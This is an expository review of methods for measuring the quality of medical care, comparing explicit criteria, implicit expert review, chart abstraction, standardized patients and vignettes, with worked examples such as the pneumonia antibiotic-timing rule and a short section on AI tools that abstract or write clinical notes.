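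The study's graphs show that the two methods' scores diverged for individual patients. When the average of the two scores was below about 60, the implicit score tended to be lower than the explicit one, and above 60 it tended to be higher. These differences partly cancel out in the overall averages. The researchers suggest that implicit reviewers can take more into account and so are harsher on poor care and more generous towards good care. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the implicit scores contained more random error, because scores that vary more include more very low and very high values.

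Although their averages were close, the two methods could also have led a manager to different conclusions about the hospitals. For COPD, doctors' implicit ratings were significantly higher in the hospitals with lower death rates (8.6 against 7.2 out of 10), but their explicit scores were almost the same in both groups. For heart failure, explicit scores were significantly higher in the hospitals with lower death rates (78% against 71%), while implicit ratings were slightly lower there.

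### How to build a structured implicit review

A form for structured implicit review can raise agreement by getting reviewers to look at the same parts of the record and by making their ratings mean the same thing. Most forms focus reviewers on the same parts by dividing care into phases or tasks, as the English form did. RAND's forms also asked closed questions, such as whether the length of stay was appropriate given the patient's condition at discharge and the plans for afterwards, with answers from "definitely yes" to "definitely no".

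The English researchers defined each point on their scale for the phases of care. A 5 meant that care fell short of best practice in one or two minor areas, and a 3 meant that it fell short in one significant area, but not in a way that could harm the patient. Reviewers therefore had to count shortcomings, though they still decided what a shortcoming was and whether it was minor. During training they discussed four invented stroke cases. The researchers chose stroke because they didn't want to influence the reviewers' standards for COPD and heart failure, the conditions in the study.

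Dharmar and colleagues gave even less guidance for their paediatric emergency form. Their two specialists reviewed 178 children without first rating practice cases together to agree on what a high or low score looked like. One gave the top mark for the discharge and follow-up plan in 10 cases and the other in 64. The ICC of 0.48 for a single reviewer's total score does not reflect this difference in generosity.

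Adding up five ratings to get that total improved agreement only slightly, although it might have been expected to cancel out errors as a long list of criteria does. For the rating of overall care alone, the single-reviewer ICC works out at about 0.43. Each reviewer's five ratings rose and fell together very closely. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.92 for one reviewer and 0.89 for the other. The reviewers may have formed one impression of the doctor's care and recorded it five times.

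The team also compared the form's scores with medication errors, which the two specialists had not judged. Pharmacists independently checked for errors among the 129 children who had received or been prescribed drugs, and found them in 34. The children with errors had an average score of 26.5 on a scale from 5 to 35, compared with 28.0 for the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small and could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

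### Why agreement is lower when the evidence is weak

Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004), in *Profiling Quality of Care*, aimed to design a more reliable review form for chronic disease. Their reviewers judged a whole year of care, in and out of hospital, rather than a single admission. Twelve physicians did 496 reviews of 70 patients' records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system. The researchers expected more agreement on hypertension (high blood pressure) and diabetes, where there is much evidence about what doctors should do, than on COPD and a mixed group of acute conditions.

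The reliability of one review was 0.46 for hypertension and also 0.46 for diabetes, but only 0.26 for COPD and 0.16 for the acute conditions. (The journal article on the English study gives the 0.46 as a figure for diabetes and heart failure, which is a mistake.) A table in *Profiling quality of care* divides the variance in the ratings into three parts, from which it is possible to see what went wrong:

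| | Hypertension | Diabetes | COPD | Acute conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between patients' care | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Differences in reviewers' severity | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Remaining noise | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Reliability | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Reliability ignoring severity | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

Reliability is the first row divided by the sum of the first three. The last row leaves out the reviewers' severity, roughly as the English researchers did when they converted ratings to ranks. This raises reliability for COPD by almost half, so published reliabilities of implicit review are comparable only if the studies handled severity in the same way.

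Reviewers' ratings contained less noise for COPD than for any other condition, but reliability was low because they found few differences between patients. If they had seen as much variation in COPD care as in diabetes care, and the noise had stayed the same, reliability would have been 0.51. For the acute conditions the noise was also much larger, and the same change would raise reliability only to 0.39. Reviewers used the full scale for every condition, so they were not avoiding extreme ratings.

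The researchers use "true quality" to mean the error-free score, which is the average over all possible reviewers. When there is good evidence, reviewers are likely to notice the same failures, so a badly treated patient will have a low average. When there is little evidence, one reviewer may approve of a treatment that another considers pointless. Their opinions cancel out, and most patients end up with a middling average. Such disagreement would also add noise, as it may have done for the acute conditions. For COPD, where there was little noise, the reviewers may have had no strong reason to rate one patient's care above another's, or the care may actually have been similar.

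The study included only two conditions with strong evidence, hypertension and diabetes, and doctors monitor both with numbers that appear repeatedly in the chart, such as blood pressure and blood sugar. Reviewers might have agreed more on these conditions because the evidence was better or because the results were easier to see. If the second explanation is right, reviewers without explicit criteria also agree most about what staff record and count, so this weakness is not unique to explicit criteria.

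These results also complicate the case for using experts where written criteria fall short. Good criteria are hardest to write where the evidence is thin, as it is for the woman with heart failure and failing kidneys, and a single expert is also least reliable there. Hofer and colleagues recommend more caution with both explicit criteria and expert review for such conditions. For hypertension and diabetes, they consider one structured implicit review a reasonable complement or alternative to explicit measures.

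Reviewers in a study of frail older people also could not tell cases apart. In *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997), Smith and colleagues had geriatricians and geriatric nurse practitioners review the records of 313 patients at eight sites. Two randomly assigned reviewers read each of 180 charts, so that some pairs shared a profession and others did not. Reviewers judged both the care and its outcome, overall and for each of eight problems such as arthritis.

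Five of the ratings of outcome had a reliability above 0.40, but none of the ratings of care did. Smith and colleagues attributed the low reliability to three causes: reviewers could not distinguish well-managed cases from badly managed ones, some reviewers were consistently harsher than others, and one profession was consistently harsher than the other. They recommended, among other things, putting more emphasis on outcomes. That would probably raise agreement, but the agreement would be about outcomes rather than care. Researchers can make ratings more reliable by changing what they measure, even without explicit criteria.

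### Do structure and training close the gap?

Reviewers using structured forms still seem to agree less than reviewers using explicit criteria, though the studies differ too much for a firm comparison. Single-reviewer reliabilities for overall care range from 0.16 for acute conditions to 0.52 for the English doctors, while the pooled explicit figures start at 0.61. The gap is smallest for conditions with good evidence, such as diabetes, where the figure is 0.56 if severity is ignored, as it was in the English study. Averaging two reviewers would raise the ordinary figure of 0.46 to about 0.63, but acute conditions would need nine reviewers to reach that level. Extra reviewers add considerable time, because the English doctors took about as long over one implicit review (18.5 minutes for COPD) as over one explicit review (19.5 minutes).

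Dharmar and colleagues, citing work by Goldman, say that structured review is more reliable than unstructured review. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, on the review of medical reports for disability benefits, argues that studies have scarcely confirmed the hope that structure would make reliability adequate. It cites an average weighted kappa of 0.31 from Goldman's meta-analysis and a range of 0.32 to 0.70 from a later review by Lilford. The two positions are compatible, since structure could improve agreement and still leave it too low for judging an individual doctor.

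There is even less evidence on training. The English reviewers had a full day of training and copies of the national guidelines, while the paediatric specialists had no joint practice, yet their reliabilities were about the same. The two studies differ in too many other ways for this to show that training is useless. The English training also concentrated on how to collect the data and deliberately did not try to change reviewers' standards. A fair test would assign similar reviewers at random to different forms or different amounts of training and give them the same charts, and none of these studies did that.

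Stronger training would probably raise agreement, but it might do so by turning implicit review into explicit review. Dharmar and colleagues withheld scoring instructions because they didn't want to raise agreement artificially. Telling reviewers to check the kidney results before rating a heart-failure patient's treatment would prevent an oversight and leave the rating to them. Telling them to give no more than 3 out of 6 whenever a patient leaves without an ACE inhibitor would also make two cardiologists agree about the woman in the invented case, but they would both mark down a correct decision.

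## Does the chart show what the clinician did?

All the reviewers compared so far worked from patients' charts, which may leave out advice that the doctor gave or include an examination that never happened. To find out how common such errors are, researchers need another source of information about the visit.

### Comparing charts with actors' reports

Luck, Peabody and colleagues (2000), in *How well does chart abstraction measure quality?*, sent standardized patients (actors) to primary care clinics at two US Veterans Affairs medical centres. Twenty randomly selected doctors each saw eight cases, two each of diabetes, COPD, coronary artery disease and low back pain, without knowing which patients were actors. The actors then completed a checklist of what the doctor had done, and abstractors scored the charts of the same 160 visits against the same criteria. *Using Standardized Patients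 to Measure Quality*, which describes how the actors worked, reports that doctors detected only 3% of them.

The average score was 68% by the actors' reports but 54% by the charts. The charts had a sensitivity of 70%, meaning that they recorded 70% of the necessary care that the actors reported. Their specificity was 81%, meaning that when an actor said an item of necessary care had not happened, the chart left it out 81% of the time and recorded it as done the other 19%.

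*Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), largely by the same team, added a third method. Doctors read descriptions of the same cases, called vignettes, and said what they would do. The average scores were 76.2% by the actors' reports, 71.0% by vignettes and 65.6% by charts.

These two papers appear to describe the same 160 visits, yet their averages differ. In *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review of such comparisons, Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009) treat them as reports from one study but don't explain the difference. It may come from the scoring. Luck's team analysed necessary and unnecessary care separately, whereas the other paper counts criteria "correctly met", which might include credit for avoiding unnecessary care. If most doctors avoided it, that credit would raise its averages. This is a guess, but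 either way the two gaps, of 14 and about 11 points, are not independent findings.

*Measuring compliance with preventive care guidelines* (Dresselhaus, Peabody and colleagues, 2000) covers seven items of preventive care, such as screening for alcohol use and advice on exercise, again in what appear to be the same visits. For all seven, scores based on the charts were lower than scores based on the actors' reports.

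In a separate, larger study, *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2004) selected 116 doctors from two Veterans Affairs centres and two private ones. The conditions this time were COPD, diabetes, vascular disease and depression. Charts again gave the lowest scores, 10 points below the actors' reports.

| Study | Doctors | Actors' reports (%) | Vignettes (%) | Charts (%) |
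|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck and colleagues | 20 | 68 | – | 54 |
| *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* | 20 | 76.2 | 71.0 | 65.6 |
| Dresselhaus and colleagues (preventive care only) | 20 | 61.7 | 48.3 | 45.8 |
| Peabody and colleagues | 116 | 73 | 68 | 63 |

All of these scores are percentages of explicit criteria met. They show how much charts distort those percentages, but not whether the criteria are the right ones.

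### How recording errors change the score

It is possible to work out the chart score in the first study from the accuracy of the charts:

chart score = (care given × share of it recorded) + (care not given × share of it recorded anyway)

= (0.68 × 0.70) + (0.32 × 0.19) ≈ 0.54

This matches the observed 54%, though the match needn't be exact because the study weighted some criteria more than others. The same figures imply that the doctors had done about 44% of the items missing from the charts. A reviewer using explicit criteria who treats "not recorded" as "not done" would count all of these as failures.

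The next table keeps the care at 68% and changes only the record-keeping.

| Share of care given that the chart records | Share of care not given that the chart records anyway | Chart score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 19% | 54% |
| 90% | 19% | 67% |
| 70% | 10% | 51% |
| 70% | 40% | 60% |

If doctors recorded 90% of what they did, their score would rise by 13 points with no change in care. A hospital that pays doctors for higher scores could get this increase by persuading them to record more. The new score of 67% would be almost exactly right on average, but only because the false entries would offset the missing ones. If doctors recorded everything they did and still made the same share of false entries, the chart score would be 74%, which is too high.

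The last two rows come close to the range that *The ethical problem of false positives* (Dresselhaus, Luck and Peabody, 2002) found among 20 doctors at two Veterans Affairs centres. Overall, 6.4% of the items measured were in the chart but not in the actor's report. The false-positive rate, which is the share of items not reported by the actor that were still in the chart, ranged from 9.8% for one doctor to 39.7% for another. Each doctor saw only eight actors, so some of that range is probably due to chance. But if two doctors really differed this much and gave identical care, their chart scores could be almost 10 points apart.

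When some doctors keep fuller or less truthful records than others, their ranking partly reflects their record-keeping, and reviewers who abstract every chart perfectly will all produce the same wrong ranking. A general tendency to write too little would do less damage because it would leave the ranking unchanged.

### How accurate are the actors?

The actors' reports may contain mistakes too. *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice* (Luck and Peabody, 2002) tested their accuracy by hiding audio recorders on actors visiting four Californian clinics. The actors had attended five training sessions, and they filled in a checklist of 35 to 45 items straight after each visit. For a mild flare-up of COPD, the items included whether the clinician asked about the patient's job and checked that the patient used their inhaler properly. A trained abstractor then scored transcripts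 of 40 visits against the same criteria.

The actors and the abstractor agreed on 91% of 1,258 items, with a kappa of 0.81. Judged against the recordings, the actors' sensitivity was 95%, compared with 70% for charts in the earlier study. Their specificity was 85%, compared with 81% for charts. About two-thirds of the disagreements were items that the actor ticked but the abstractor couldn't find in the transcript. The researchers attributed this to having told the actors to give the doctor the benefit of the doubt.

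If the actors in the first study were equally accurate, their errors made little difference to the average. A reported 68% would mean that clinicians actually gave about 66% of the care, so the gap between the charts and the truth would be 12 points instead of 14.

The actors' errors matter more for the supposed false entries in the charts. Of every 1,000 items of necessary care, the actors report 680 and the doctors really carried out about 662. With a sensitivity of 95%, the actors would miss about 33 of the 662. These figures imply that charts record about three-quarters of the care doctors give, so about 25 of those 33 would be in the charts and would be wrongly counted as false entries. The charts contain about 61 apparent false entries per 1,000 items, so the actors' lapses could explain around 40% of them. This assumes that actors' and charts' errors are independent. On the same assumption,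 the charts' real sensitivity would be about 75% and their specificity about 87%.

The recordings could not confirm physical examinations that doctors carry out silently, so the researchers left out 287 such items. Dresselhaus and colleagues found more false positives for physical examination and diagnosis than for history or treatment. A doctor might check the actor's ankles for swelling without the actor noticing, or write down a diagnosis without mentioning it. Hrisos and colleagues describe a paediatric study in which charts contained diagnoses and drug names that nobody had spoken on the tape. Some entries that look false may therefore describe things that a patient couldn't see or hear. Dresselhaus's team doubted that most of the doctors regularly falsified their notes, but could not rule out deliberate false entries in some cases.

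Another difficulty is that doctors said they had detected the actor in 27 of the 40 recorded visits. This matters little for the comparison with the tape, since the actor still had to report what happened. But a doctor who realises that a patient is an actor has little reason to write careful notes, which would make charts look worse than they normally are. This is unlikely to explain the gap in the first study, where doctors detected few of the actors.

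### What charts record well and badly

Sensitivity averaged 70% but differed greatly between kinds of care. In the largest study reviewed by Hrisos and colleagues, observers watched 4,454 visits to family doctors in Ohio. The charts recorded 92% of the laboratory tests that doctors ordered but only 8% of their advice on diet. In ten general practices in Nottinghamshire, researchers compared charts with audiotapes and found that the charts recorded 83% of blood pressure measurements, 31% of advice on smoking and 29% of advice on alcohol.

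These results complicate the criticism that explicit criteria favour what is easy to count. The charts were most accurate about tests and measurements, so a list limited to these describes what happened more accurately than one that includes counselling. If a designer adds "advised the patient to stop smoking" to make the list more complete, most doctors who gave the advice may fail the item. The English researchers therefore had good reason to drop criteria that reviewers probably couldn't check from the notes. But a hospital that uses the shorter list learns nothing about whether doctors give such advice.

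The review also includes a Dutch study of 35 general practitioners that compared charts with actors' reports. The correlation was 0.54 overall, 0.75 for laboratory tests and only 0.17 for history-taking. Reviewers could not have improved on the overall figure even by abstracting the charts without error, although mistakes by the actors may explain some of the shortfall.

Charts can also leave out the facts that make a patient an exception. UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004), a university account of the larger vignette study, mentions related work by the same team in which charts correctly noted a patient's second condition in only 27% of cases. Some doctors may have missed the condition, and others may have recognised it but not written it down. Either way, a measure that excuses doctors from prescribing an ACE inhibitor to patients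 with failing kidneys works only if the chart records the kidney problem.

Most of this evidence is old. The review's search ended in August 2004, and the first American study took place in 1997. Electronic records now let a doctor insert a whole normal examination with a few clicks, which could reduce omissions and increase false entries.

### Experts read the same charts

Reviews based on overall judgment have the same problems. A cardiologist judging the care of the woman with heart failure reads the same notes as the technician with a form. If her doctor explained aloud why an ACE inhibitor was dangerous but didn't write it down, neither reviewer will know.

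An expert may cope better with omissions. A prescription for nicotine patches suggests that somebody discussed smoking, and an order for the right blood tests suggests that the doctor thought about the kidneys. An abstractor who follows the form strictly can't give credit for care that the chart only implies. But an expert may be too willing to assume that a doctor who writes well also examines patients well. The studies with actors do not show which tendency is stronger, because they scored the charts against explicit criteria and did not collect overall ratings from experts. Researchers could test this by giving charts of visits by standardized patients to both kinds of reviewer and comparing each set of scores with what happened in the visits.

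False entries are harder for an expert to correct. If the chart falsely records that the doctor listened to the patient's lungs, every reviewer will credit the examination. Because they all make the same error, averaging their scores will not remove it.

Experts may also miss a mistake when the doctor's notes are consistent with it. Suppose a doctor doesn't ask the question that would have revealed an unusual cause of the patient's symptoms. The notes will describe an ordinary case and ordinary treatment, and a reviewer may find nothing wrong. *Uncharted territory* draws on a study that sent actors posing as patients, unannounced, to 111 specialists in internal medicine. Because the researchers knew the correct answer to each case, they could tell which errors a review of the notes would reveal.

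The actors could also have given overall ratings, but Luck and Peabody decided against rating scales, partly out of concern that different raters would agree less. This is a clear example of researchers choosing explicit criteria to improve agreement, although they were choosing a whole method rather than dropping particular items.

### Do vignettes avoid the problem?

Vignettes don't depend on the chart and cost much less than actors. Every doctor answers questions about the same case, so differences between patients can't distort the comparison. Researchers can also describe a patient for whom the usual rule is wrong and see what each doctor would decide, without relying on the doctor to write down a reason.

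In both American studies, the average vignette score was about 5 points below the actors' average, roughly half the gap for charts. For preventive care, however, the vignettes averaged 48.3%, only slightly above the charts' 45.8% and well below the actors' 61.7%. The doctors apparently gave more preventive care than they mentioned in their answers about a case on paper.

Similar averages can also be misleading. Hrisos and colleagues describe a study in which Dutch general practitioners dealt with a urinary tract infection, first with an actor playing the patient and two months later on paper. They carried out an average of 10.04 actions with the actor and listed 9.88 on paper. But on paper they listed too few obligatory actions and too many less important or superfluous ones, and these errors cancelled out in the total.

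A vignette measures what a doctor says they would do, which may differ from what they do on a busy day. *Know-do gaps for cardiovascular disease care in Cambodia* studies this difference by using vignettes to measure clinicians' knowledge and comparing the answers with observed consultations. In the American studies, doctors on average did more with the actors than they had described on paper, so a gap between knowledge and practice cannot explain the lower vignette scores. It could still explain any cases where vignettes overstated the care that particular doctors gave, or particular kinds of care.

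### Language models that read or write charts

A language model can do the abstractor's job by answering set questions from a chart, but its answers may match the chart and still misstate what the clinician did if the chart is inaccurate. Other AI tools draft the note from a recording of the visit, so they can change how accurate the chart is.

Researchers can test a model that abstracts charts by comparing its answers with those of trained human abstractors, but this shows only whether the model reads charts as they do. If a model had matched the abstractors on every item in the first American study, it would also have scored the doctors at 54% and missed 30% of the necessary care that the actors reported. The comparison also counts it as the model's error when the model finds an entry that the abstractor overlooked. Using several abstractors and settling their disagreements would help with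 that, but all of them would still depend on the chart. To test the model against the care delivered, researchers would have to run it on charts from visits that were observed, recorded, or made by standardized patients.

A tool that writes notes could raise a clinic's quality score without improving care. If the tool increased the share of care recorded from 70% to 90%, the score would rise by the 13 points calculated earlier. A health ministry comparing that clinic with one where doctors still write their own notes could mistake the increase for better care.

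The improvement would probably be greatest for advice and counselling, which doctors give aloud and often don't write down. Physical examinations would be harder to capture. In the hidden-recorder study, the 287 items the researchers could not check by ear made up almost a fifth of the items on the actors' checklists. The Nottinghamshire tapes also missed some blood pressure measurements that were in the charts. A tool that relies on sound will miss such things unless the doctor describes them aloud or adds them afterwards. It will also miss a doctor's unspoken reasoning, such as avoiding an ACE inhibitor because of last year's kidney problems.

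False entries could push the score above the true figure. If the tool recorded 90% of the care given but also 30% of the care not given, perhaps by turning a casual "that all looks fine" into a full normal examination, the chart score would be about 71%, compared with the 68% of care that the doctors actually gave.

How well a test can detect these errors depends on what it compares the notes with. Doctors' own notes are a poor standard if they leave out 30% of the care, because a tool that includes more of it would appear to be adding things. A transcript can show whether the note matches the conversation, but it captures little of a silent examination. Standardized patients could report on both, so researchers could send them to clinics before and after the clinics adopt the tool to see whether care changes along with the chart scores.

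## Do explicit criteria miss clinical judgment?

Even if every chart were accurate and complete, a reviewer working from a list would see only part of what the clinician had to decide, because most lists start from a diagnosis. If the chart records heart failure, the reviewer checks the treatment against the heart-failure criteria. But if a blood clot in the lungs caused the patient's breathlessness, her doctor could meet every criterion while treating the wrong disease.

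Explicit criteria can miss other decisions too. A doctor who orders a kidney test but ignores an alarming result still meets the item "kidney function tested". So does one who orders the test two days late, unless the item sets a time limit. For a patient with heart failure, diabetes and failing kidneys, three lists apply and their recommendations can conflict, so a doctor who sensibly follows one may score lower on another. The care of the woman in the invented case would fail a criterion that allowed no exceptions, because her doctor rightly withheld a drug.

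A designer who anticipated these situations could write an item for each. Only evidence can show how often the lists in use go wrong like this.

### Nurses with criteria, physicians without

Weingart, Davis and colleagues (2002) compared explicit and implicit review for 1,025 patients aged 65 or over from 42 hospitals in California and Connecticut. All had Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. A computer program picked out patients whose 1994 discharge records suggested one of 20 complications, and the researchers added a comparison group without these signs. Nurses reviewed the charts against explicit criteria, and physicians gave implicit judgments of the same cases. The nurses and physicians worked for Peer Review Organizations, which looked for substandard care for Medicare.

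In the comparison mentioned earlier, nurses and physicians agreed better about complications than about the quality of care. For complications, the kappas were 0.59 for medical patients and 0.36 for surgical patients. For quality, they were 0.13 and 0.00, so the two groups agreed about the quality of surgical patients' care no more than chance would predict.

Nurses and physicians each found quality problems that the other group did not, according to a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which supported the study. Nurses found problems that physicians did not in 52% of cases where a surgical patient fell or broke a hip in hospital, the highest rate for any type of complication. Physicians found problems that nurses did not most often when a patient had bled after a procedure, in 31% of cases. If the nurses' criteria had only been too strict, nearly all the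 disagreements would have been over problems that nurses found and physicians did not.

The physicians' written comments give some idea of why they disagreed. They said that a quality problem was unavoidable, was a small lapse in otherwise satisfactory care, was present when the patient arrived, or had done no harm. Deciding that a problem was unavoidable takes the kind of judgment that critics say a list leaves out. The absence of harm is a much weaker excuse. A nurse who forgets to raise the rails on a confused patient's bed has made a mistake even if the patient isn't hurt. Weingart and colleagues suggest that physicians may not regard a problem as substandard care if it happens in every hospital. If so, the criteria may have caught failings that the physicians had become used to.

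The physicians' judgments also had faults. In *Physician-reviewers' perceptions and judgments about quality of care*, Weingart and colleagues (2001) looked at what made physicians question the care of 1,134 Medicare patients, again from 42 hospitals in the two states. The physicians questioned care more often if the patient had died or come to serious harm, if there had been a technical mishap, or if the notes were inadequate. Some of this is reasonable, since bad care does cause deaths. But a physician who knows that the patient died may judge a sensible decision more harshly than one who doesn't know.

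Unreliable reviewing alone probably doesn't explain the kappa of zero. In the English study, nurses and other clinical staff reached a reliability of 0.74 with explicit criteria, and a single physician's implicit review had a reliability of 0.16 to 0.52 in the studies described earlier. If the reviewers here had been equally reliable and had all assessed the same thing, the correlation between the two sets of scores would have been between 0.34 (√(0.74 × 0.16)) and 0.62 (√(0.74 × 0.52)). Kappa isn't the same as a correlation, and it falls when one group finds problems much more often than the other, but it would still have been above zero. So unless these reviews were far less reliable than others, the nurses and physicians were looking for largely different things in the surgical cases.

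The difference may have come from the reviewers' professions rather than the criteria, because every nurse used criteria and every physician judged freely. A nurse without criteria might still have objected to the falls, and a physician with the nurses' form might have reached the nurses' verdicts. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed some nurses and some physicians to use each method. Explicit and implicit scores also don't always differ. They agreed well in a later study of 26 Veterans Affairs sites, which Healthcare Economist summarises.

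### Cancer-screening targets

When two reviewers disagree, it is often unclear which one is right. But some criteria, including some cancer screening targets, lead to verdicts that hardly any doctor would defend.

The Department of Veterans Affairs rated its hospitals by the share of eligible patients they screened. Walter and colleagues argued in 2004 that its bowel cancer target counted unscreened patients as failures even if they were too ill to benefit or had declined the test. Screening finds cancers that would otherwise cause harm years later, but the discomfort and risks of the test, and of any surgery that follows, are immediate. A man who is likely to die of heart failure within two years is therefore unlikely to benefit from a bowel cancer test and could be seriously harmed by it.

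Heineken, Wenell and colleagues, including Walter, did a similar check for breast and cervical cancer screening in *Problems with Using Women's Cancer Screening Rates to Measure Performance* (2009). An audit had found that the San Francisco Veterans Affairs hospital screened too few women. The researchers reviewed the charts of the women the audit had counted as failures and concluded that both the auditing process and the use of screening rates to measure performance were flawed.

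Suppose a clinic has 100 patients in the right age range for screening. Twenty are too ill to benefit, and another 10 understand the test and refuse it. A doctor who screens only the other 70 scores 70%. A second doctor, with identical patients, also screens 15 of the 20 who are too ill, and scores 85%. Two abstractors could agree perfectly on both scores, even though the higher score went to the doctor who gave 15 patients a test that couldn't benefit them.

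Leaving the 30 patients out of the calculation would give both doctors 100%. The first doctor would no longer lose marks for good decisions, but penalizing the second for bad ones would take a separate criterion that counts tests on patients who are too ill to benefit. Both changes require someone to decide who is too ill, which means estimating how long a patient will live. A designer could turn that into a rule based on age and diagnoses, or leave it to the patient's doctor and accept that some will use the exception to hide missed tests.

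### The four-hour antibiotic rule

In the screening example, the criterion gave good decisions a low score. A criterion can also change the decisions themselves. Many doctors believe this happened when an American rule required hospitals to report the percentage of their pneumonia patients who received antibiotics within four hours of arriving. There were good reasons to hurry. *Pay for performance for antibiotic timing in pneumonia* (2006) notes that patients who get antibiotics early tend to do better, even after adjustment for how ill they are.

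The measure is also easy to score, because the abstractor only has to compare two times in the chart. But it applies to patients who turn out to have pneumonia, and emergency doctors don't know in advance which patients those are. Heart failure, a blood clot and pneumonia can all make a patient breathless. According to HCPLive, researchers found that some patients waited more than four hours because doctors were considering other diagnoses or because of overcrowding.

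Suppose 100 breathless patients arrive at a hospital and 30 have pneumonia, which is obvious in 20 cases. A careful doctor treats those 20 at once and waits for test results on the others, so the hospital scores 67% for prompt treatment (20 out of 30). If a doctor instead gives antibiotics to all 100 on arrival, the hospital scores 100%, because the calculation leaves out the 70 patients who didn't need them.

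Several studies found signs that doctors had moved in this direction. Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, in *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, compared patients admitted for pneumonia in 2003 with those admitted in 2005, when the four-hour rule applied. The share whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 75.9% to 58.9%, and the average number of antibiotics per patient rose from 1.39 to 1.66. Deaths did not differ significantly.

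American Medical News (2008) reports that a second study, in the *Archives of Internal Medicine*, concluded that the pressure of public reporting made doctors 39% more likely to misdiagnose pneumonia. AHRQ PSNet's *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* also reports that the study found efforts to meet the measure made diagnosis less accurate. The 39% is a relative figure, so it doesn't show how many patients doctors misdiagnosed. American Medical News also reports that researchers linked a severe outbreak of *Clostridium difficile* at a small rural hospital to overuse of antibiotics resulting from the rule. Antibiotics can bring on this bowel infection.

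National data, by contrast, show no significant change in how often doctors diagnosed pneumonia after public reporting began. *Reporting hospitals' antibiotic timing in pneumonia* (Friedberg, Mehrotra and Linder, 2009) used a survey of 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of visits before reporting began and 11% afterwards.

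Suppose that doctors across the country had followed the pattern at Kanwar's hospital, where the share of pneumonia diagnoses that were correct fell from 75.9% to 58.9%. If they diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of visits at first, then 7.6% of visits really involved pneumonia. If that share stayed the same, they would later have diagnosed pneumonia in 7.6 ÷ 0.589, or about 12.9%, of visits. The survey's 11% is well below that, which suggests that the national effect was smaller, if there was one. The comparison is rough, because Kanwar's patients had all been admitted and many of those in the survey went home. Public reporting also began only in 2004, so the survey covered little of the period when hospitals were under pressure.

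So the rule probably harmed diagnosis at some hospitals, but it's less clear that it did so across the country. Even so, the limit, which had dropped from eight hours in 2003 to four in 2005, was back up to six by 2008, according to *Time to Antibiotics for Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (2012). *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (2008) attributes the increase to the criticism that doctors had to act before they were sure of the diagnosis. Donabedian had said that people can challenge explicit criteria because they can read them, and the critics were able to challenge this rule for that reason.

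In their 2008 paper, Wachter and colleagues drew several lessons from the episode. The main one is that a result from patients with a known diagnosis may not hold for patients not yet diagnosed. They also wanted the people who would work under a measure to help develop it, and for some measures they preferred performance bands, such as 80 to 100%, to a demand for perfection. In a post for the Society of Hospital Medicine, one of them calls the four-hour rule a failed measure. A band would remove the pressure to treat the last few doubtful cases, but it wouldn't have helped the careful doctor above, who scored only 67%.

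Reviewers can also use explicit criteria to test a diagnosis directly. A study of about 17,000 patients in 48 Michigan hospitals counted a diagnosis of pneumonia as inappropriate if the patient had fewer than two of its signs or symptoms, or if chest imaging was negative. Medicine Today's *Pneumonia is misdiagnosed often in hospitalised patients* (2024) reports that 12% of the diagnoses were inappropriate by that standard, and that nearly 90% of the inappropriately diagnosed patients still got a full course of antibiotics. AHRQ PSNet's *Inappropriate diagnosis of pneumonia among hospitalized adults* (2024) reports that about a quarter of the inappropriately diagnosed patients had an adverse event linked to antibiotics.

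If regulators had measured inappropriate diagnosis alongside the four-hour rule, a hospital that gave antibiotics to everyone would have scored better on timing but worse on diagnosis. But the diagnostic criterion has exceptions too. Pines, an emergency physician quoted by HCPLive, describes "occult" pneumonia in patients who have unusual symptoms or can't explain what is wrong. A doctor who correctly suspected it in a patient with only one typical symptom would have made an inappropriate diagnosis under the Michigan definition.

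### Do checklists reward expertise?

Examinations of clinical skills allow a more direct test of whether lists miss judgment. Candidates usually move between timed stations, dealing at each with an actor or a model while an examiner watches. Some examiners tick off actions on a checklist, such as "asks about allergies". Others use global rating scales to judge broader qualities, such as how well the candidate organised the interview. A checklist is explicit review, and a global rating scale is close to structured implicit review. The examiner sees everything the candidate does, so poor charts can't affect the result. Candidates' level of training also gives researchers a rough idea of who should do best.

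In 1999 Hodges and colleagues had medical students, trainee family doctors and experienced family doctors interview actors playing patients. The experienced doctors received the highest global ratings but scored worse than the other two groups on the checklists. A likely reason is that an experienced doctor can reach a diagnosis with a few well-chosen questions, while a student who doesn't yet know which questions matter asks all of them and gets a mark for each. But the global ratings may be misleading too, since examiners could have been responding to the experienced doctors' confident manner.

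To test technical skill, Regehr and colleagues (1998) had 53 surgery residents with one to six years of training perform eight simulated operations. Two surgeons marked each operation. One filled in a checklist and then a global rating scale, and the other used only the global scale. Checklist scores alone accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training. Adding the same surgeon's global ratings raised this to 71%.

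The surgeons may have rated some senior residents higher because they recognised them. But the researchers found a very similar pattern when they used the scores to predict independent assessments of the finished operations. Filling in a checklist beforehand also did not make the global ratings more reliable or valid.

In this study the checklists were less consistent and less valid than the global ratings. Reliability across stations was 0.79 for checklists and 0.85 to 0.89 for global ratings. Reliability across stations measures whether a resident who does well at one operation also does well at the next, not whether two surgeons using the same checklist would agree.

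The attenuation formula described earlier can separate the effects of inconsistency and missing content. The correlation with training was √0.584, or 0.76, for checklist scores and at most √0.711, or 0.84, for the first surgeon's global ratings. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the score's reliability gives 0.86 and 0.89, the values expected over an endless series of operations, so most of the gap disappears. The global ratings did better mainly because they varied less from operation to operation, and the checklists seem to have left out little that mattered for this comparison.

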